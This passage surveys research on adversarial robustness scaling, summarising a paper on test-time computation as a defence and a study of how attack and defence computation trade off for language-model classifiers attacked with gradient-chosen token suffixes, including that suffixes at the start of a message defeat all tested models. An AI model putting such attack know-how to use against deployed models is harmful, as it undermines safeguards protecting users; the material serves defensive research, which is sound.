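Defenders can also use more computation when the model is running. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can help considerably if training has first enabled the model to use the extra computation against an attack. The experiments mostly used small models that take both images and text. Better performance on clean inputs did not guarantee better performance on attacked ones. The paper recommends adversarial training mainly for applications where security matters, because it can lower ordinary performance.

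### When the attacker also spends more

The image experiments above mostly hold the attacker's effort fixed while the defender's grows. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied both, but they studied language models, so their results are only indirect evidence about vision. They trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights to classify text, for example as spam or not, and then trained them further on attacked examples. The attacker used gradients to choose ten tokens (pieces of text) to add to the end of each message.

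They asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line, which means that

attack computation ∝ (defence computation)^s

where s is the slope of the line. For every model size, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. So when both sides double their spending, the attack succeeds more often.

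Larger models shifted the balance between attack and defence towards the defender. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than small models to reach the same robustness, although each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. Attacking them also took more computation. Howe and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will eventually take more computation than defending it. None of the models they tested had reached that point.

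The trade-off was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. When the attacker placed the tokens near the end of the message instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. The slopes may not apply to images, because an attacker can adjust pixel values almost continuously along the gradient but has to choose text from a fixed set of tokens.
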